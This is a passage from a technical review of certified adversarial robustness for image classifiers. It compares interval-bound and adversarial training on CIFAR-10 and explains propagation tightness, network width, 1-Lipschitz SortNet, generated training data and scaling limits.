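For CTBench, Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with both adversarial and certified methods, which makes it possible to separate the accuracy lost by training for robustness from the further accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. Their strongest adversarial method is EDAC, a variant of PGD training designed to generalize better to new images.

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
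|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 91.27% | – | – |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 8/255, EDAC lowers standard accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 24.7. Training for verifiability therefore reduces standard accuracy about twice as much as training for empirical robustness. MTL-IBP's empirical robust accuracy is also 6.5 points below EDAC's. At 2/255 both reductions in standard accuracy are smaller, but the one for verifiability (10.4 points) is about five times the one for empirical robustness (2.1 points).

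A better verifier would raise certified accuracy very little. Of every 100 test images at a perturbation radius of 8/255, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies about 46 without any perturbation, and an attack succeeds on another 18. The verifier certifies 35 and leaves fewer than one undecided, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.3 points.

The split depends on which adversarially trained network serves as the reference. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used a teacher at 8/255 with a standard accuracy of 73.55% and an empirical robust accuracy of 41.99%. With that teacher as the reference, robustness accounts for 17.7 points of the accuracy gap and verifiability for 19.9. The gap also depends on how researchers balance standard and certified accuracy. The most accurate IBP network in the search by Kaulen and colleagues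 reached 62.20% standard accuracy, still almost 17 points below EDAC, and its certified accuracy was only 28.33%.

In the distillation paper, nearly all of the loss in standard accuracy appears when an interval term is added to training. Students trained without the term kept most of their teachers' standard accuracy. At 2/255, one student reached 88.64% without the term, and a student of the same teacher reached 79.21% with it. At 8/255, the figures were 77.08% and 53.69%, although the teachers differed.

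The teacher and student have the same architecture, so CNN7 is large enough to be much more accurate than its certified versions. De Palma also found that his certified student was less accurate than its teacher, by 23.0 points at 8/255, 6.7 points at 2/255 and 3.4 points on TinyImageNet. He thinks the larger gap at 8/255 is why distillation helps less at that radius.

On MNIST, certified training loses almost no standard accuracy. At ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18%, against 99.50% for normal training. Any explanation of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 has to account for why the same method loses so much more there.

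### Propagation tightness

Interval bounds are useful only if the weights keep them narrow, and this restricts what the network can compute. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the restriction with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

propagation tightness = radius of the exact output range / radius of the interval bounds

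A ratio of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a ratio near 0 means they are far too wide. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the exact radius comes from |W₂W₁| and the interval radius from |W₂||W₁|. The interval radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

Removing the ReLUs from the two-ReLU network makes it linear:

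z = 3.5 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 3.5 − 2·x1

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the exact radius is 2. Interval arithmetic gives each bracket a radius of 2 and adds the radii to get 4, so the propagation tightness is 1/2.

The ratio depends on the products of the weights along each path from an input through a hidden neuron to an output. For x1, both products are −1. For x2, they are −1 and +1, which cancel in the real output but not in the interval bounds. The ratio is 1 only if no input-output pair has two products with opposite signs.

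There are two ways to achieve this in the example. One is to shrink x2's weight w to zero, which raises the ratio, 1/(1 + w), to 1 but makes the network ignore x2. The other is to flip a sign so that x2 enters both brackets positively. The intervals are then exact, but the network loses the cancellation that made it robust, and its margin, now 3.5 − 2·x1 − 2·x2, can fall to −0.5.

The condition becomes stricter with several outputs. Suppose every hidden neuron is connected to two inputs, A and B, and to two class scores. If A raises both scores and B raises the first, then B must also raise the second, so B cannot be evidence for one class and against the other. For d inputs and d outputs connected in this way, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d is 10.

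Setting weights to zero so that each input connects only to its own hidden neuron prevents cancellation between paths, because only one path then leads from any input to any output. But this requires as many hidden neurons as inputs, and the neurons can no longer combine inputs.

A randomly initialised network is far from meeting these conditions. With two linear layers and 500 hidden neurons, the expected ratio is about 0.056, and it shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Making all the weights smaller doesn't help, because both radii shrink by the same factor. Training has to change the signs of weights or push some of them towards zero.

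In a ReLU network, the ratio also depends on which neurons are on, so Mao, Müller and colleagues estimated it using the on/off pattern at the unperturbed image. On a small MNIST network, the estimate differed from the exact ratio by an average of at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

### Does tightness explain the lost accuracy?

The table gives standard accuracy and propagation tightness for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so the training details differ.

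| Training | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Propagation tightness, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Propagation tightness, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

At both radii, accuracy falls as propagation tightness rises. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on intervals makes networks easier to certify but lowers their standard accuracy. The figures at 2/255 fit this conclusion well, since the largest drop in accuracy comes between SABR and IBP, where tightness rises from 0.182 to 0.803.

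At 8/255, something other than propagation tightness seems to account for most of the lost accuracy. COLT is 17.6 points less accurate than PGD training, although its tightness ratio is only 0.057 and it doesn't train on interval bounds. SABR's ratio is much higher, at 0.950, but it is only another 3.5 points less accurate. At this radius, high propagation tightness may be only one of several ways that making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy.

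Varying the size of SABR's small box gives more direct evidence, because the rest of the method stays the same. On CNN7 at 2/255, shrinking the box from the full radius to 40% of it lowered the ratio to below 0.5 and improved both standard and certified accuracy. Training on full intervals had restricted the weights more than necessary.

The relationship between propagation tightness and certified accuracy depends on the perturbation radius. On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the restrictions that come with high tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, a little over one brightness step, and increased it from 0.01 upwards. Mao and colleagues found a similar divide in CTBench. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy consistently had the lowest propagation tightness. At large radii there was no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness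 could have very different certified accuracies.

This is consistent with the best mixed losses, which weight the interval loss much more heavily at 8/255. Tighter relaxations would in principle restrict the weights less, but training with them by gradient descent works poorly at this radius.

### Inactive neurons, width and depth

Training on intervals also turns many neurons off, which could leave a network with too little working capacity. CTBench (Mao et al.) reports that 35.79% of neurons are on for an unperturbed image in a network trained normally on CIFAR-10. At the larger radius, adversarially trained networks had a higher share of neurons on than the normally trained network, but none of the networks from certified training methods did.

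However, inactive neurons do not always reduce accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left more neurons inactive than IBP but produced networks with higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, where the task is harder, they kept more neurons active than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on keeping the neurons a task requires. Their data are consistent with this but do not show that inactive neurons cause the loss of accuracy.

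A more direct test is to give the network more neurons. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP at 2/255 and counted the training images that the intervals could certify. The count peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though more layers should make the training images easier to fit. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, the number of certified images rose steadily, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

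A theorem about linear layers helps explain why width matters. Suppose images with d pixel values vary in only k directions. A layer of k neurons can then compress them, and the next layer can reconstruct them exactly. But interval arithmetic widens a box passed through both layers by a factor of about 2k/π on average, if d is very large and the directions are random. For k = 100 that factor is about 64, whereas the exact output range is only about 8 times as wide as the input box. A layer with d neurons could copy each pixel value separately, and the box would not grow.

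The gains on test images were small. This table compares the standard CNN7 with a version twice as wide on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy, usual width | Standard accuracy, double width | Certified accuracy, usual width | Certified accuracy, double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% | 68.06% | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% | 80.46% | 60.87% | 62.03% |
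| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% | 79.89% | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% | 47.83% | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% | 51.56% | 34.12% | 34.95% |

The paper says that greater width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but certified accuracy fell slightly for IBP at 8/255. Doubling the width at this radius added less than one point of standard accuracy, while the gap to EDAC is about 25 points. Having too few neurons is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

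### Images that no method certifies

If different training methods failed on different images, combining their strengths might close much of the gap. To test whether the methods do fail on different images, Mao and colleagues trained six networks, each with a different method, and counted how many could be certified on each CIFAR-10 test image. They then compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

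| ε | Certified for none of the six | Expected if independent | Certified for all six | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

At 8/255, the best single network certifies 35.41% of the test images. Choosing the best network for each image would raise this to only 47.94%. None of the six methods certifies the remaining images, which are more than half of the test set.

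Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might work better if it started with easy images. Some overlap is unsurprising, since classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. These six networks also share an architecture and all use interval bounds in training, so the difficulty could come from the method as well as from the images.

Most of the 5,206 images are not hard to recognise. The normally trained CNN7 misclassifies only 873 test images, so it classifies at least 4,333 of the 5,206 correctly. The requirement to keep the answer provably constant within 8/255 makes these images hard.

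### A different type of network

SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, higher than any of the ReLU networks. It is 1-Lipschitz, which means that if no pixel value changes by more than ε, no class score can change by more than ε either.

This makes certification very simple. In the worst case the true class's score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule, which for ℓ∞ perturbations is

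certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / 2L

where L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change. For a 1-Lipschitz network L is 1, so a margin above 16/255 proves robustness at 8/255. The proof takes one forward pass and needs neither a relaxation nor a search.

Ordinary ReLU networks also have Lipschitz constants, but the easy way to bound them is to multiply the constants of the layers, which usually gives a bound that is much too large. In the two-ReLU network, each linear layer can double a change, so the product is 4. Since the output is the margin, the guarantee is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, the same useless bound that intervals give. The network actually amplifies changes by at most 2, and using that constant would give the exact minimum of 1.5.

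1-Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by using only layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants cannot exceed 1. Sorting a list is one such operation, because if each number changes by at most ε, the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most ε.

De Palma takes SortNet's lead at this radius as a sign that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime". In theory, ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any robust classifier, so any such limitation would have to concern the network's size or how well it can be trained.

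SortNet certifies more of the images it classifies correctly than MTL-IBP does, but its standard accuracy at 8/255 is about the same (54.84% versus 54.28%). The loss of standard accuracy is therefore not limited to networks that use ReLUs or interval bounds.

SortNet trails the leading ReLU networks at 2/255, where its standard accuracy is 67.72%, but much of their advantage in certified accuracy comes from branch and bound. No ReLU network in CTBench exceeded 54.86% certified accuracy when certified by a relaxation alone, compared with SortNet's 56.94%. SortNet also trails on TinyImageNet, where it certifies 18.18% at 1/255.

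### More training data

Extra training images improve the empirical robustness of adversarially trained networks. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that these images can come from generative models that have seen only the original training set. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tried the same approach with certified networks, using up to 10 million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with seven generated images for every three real ones.

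The table shows results at a perturbation radius of 8/255 for two 1-Lipschitz networks, SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net. Each row gives the best certified accuracy with generated images for one training length. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a common way to limit overfitting.

| Network | Epochs | Standard accuracy, real images only | Certified accuracy, real images only | Standard accuracy, with generated images | Certified accuracy, with generated images |
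|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 57.19% | 34.00% | 62.02% | 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 53.38% | 39.72% | 53.29% | 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 54.81% | 36.50% | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The generated images raise SortNet's certified accuracy by 5.3 points without dropout but only 1.6 with it, because their effect partly overlaps with that of dropout. SortNet's best result is 1.4 points above the published 40.39%, and its standard accuracy hardly changes. ℓ∞-dist Net gains more, including almost five points of standard accuracy, and scores well above MTL-IBP in both standard and certified accuracy.

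Altstidl and colleagues found that the gain from adding generated images to the training data was larger for networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) proposes a different reason for the gain, based on experiments with Lipschitz networks. Generated images were easier to classify on average, which may let training concentrate on a robust boundary instead of on a few hard images. Training only on generated images made the results worse.

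Neither explanation gives much reason to expect better accuracy from IBP at 8/255. Altstidl and colleagues did not test ReLU networks trained with intervals, but CTBench includes indirect evidence. A penalty on the size of the weights usually helps a network that overfits. At 2/255, a small penalty raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%. At 8/255, the same penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%, and every certified method did best with no penalty. These networks seem to have trouble fitting even their training images.

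### Scale

ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with about 1.28 million training images, is among the largest datasets used for certified training. On this dataset, De Palma's CC-Dist networks have an average standard accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12% at a perturbation radius of 1/255. An adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture reached a standard accuracy of 40.30%. Verification took roughly 12 days, three times as long as training. The architecture is a slightly modified CNN7, which has about 17 million parameters in its usual form and is small by current standards.

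Empirical robustness has benefited much more from scale than certified robustness has. Researchers have reached about 74% empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by scaling up adversarial training. EDAC reached 42.48% on CNN7, so larger networks, more data and better training have added more than 30 points.

The best certified accuracy at this radius is SortNet's 41.78% with generated images, about 32 points below the best empirical result. With the same architecture and training images, MTL-IBP's empirical robust accuracy is only 6.5 points below EDAC's. Most of the gap between the best empirical and certified results therefore comes from improvements that certified training has not been able to use.

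A larger network with 74% empirical robust accuracy fails on about 2,600 test images. It must therefore withstand the known attacks on at least half of the 5,206 images that none of the six certified CNN7 networks could handle. An image that all six fail on is thus not necessarily too hard for a larger network, although no one has proved that the larger network is robust on these images.

Certified training is hard to scale to larger networks. Interval bounds loosen as networks become deeper, and complete verification can take exponentially longer as networks grow. 1-Lipschitz networks avoid both problems, but SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net consist mostly of fully connected layers, whose computation grows with the square of their width. Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions required too much computation to train.

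Randomised smoothing can be applied to a network of any size. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, with a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty. So far it works poorly against ℓ∞ perturbations. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, a recent version certified at most 14.57% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255.
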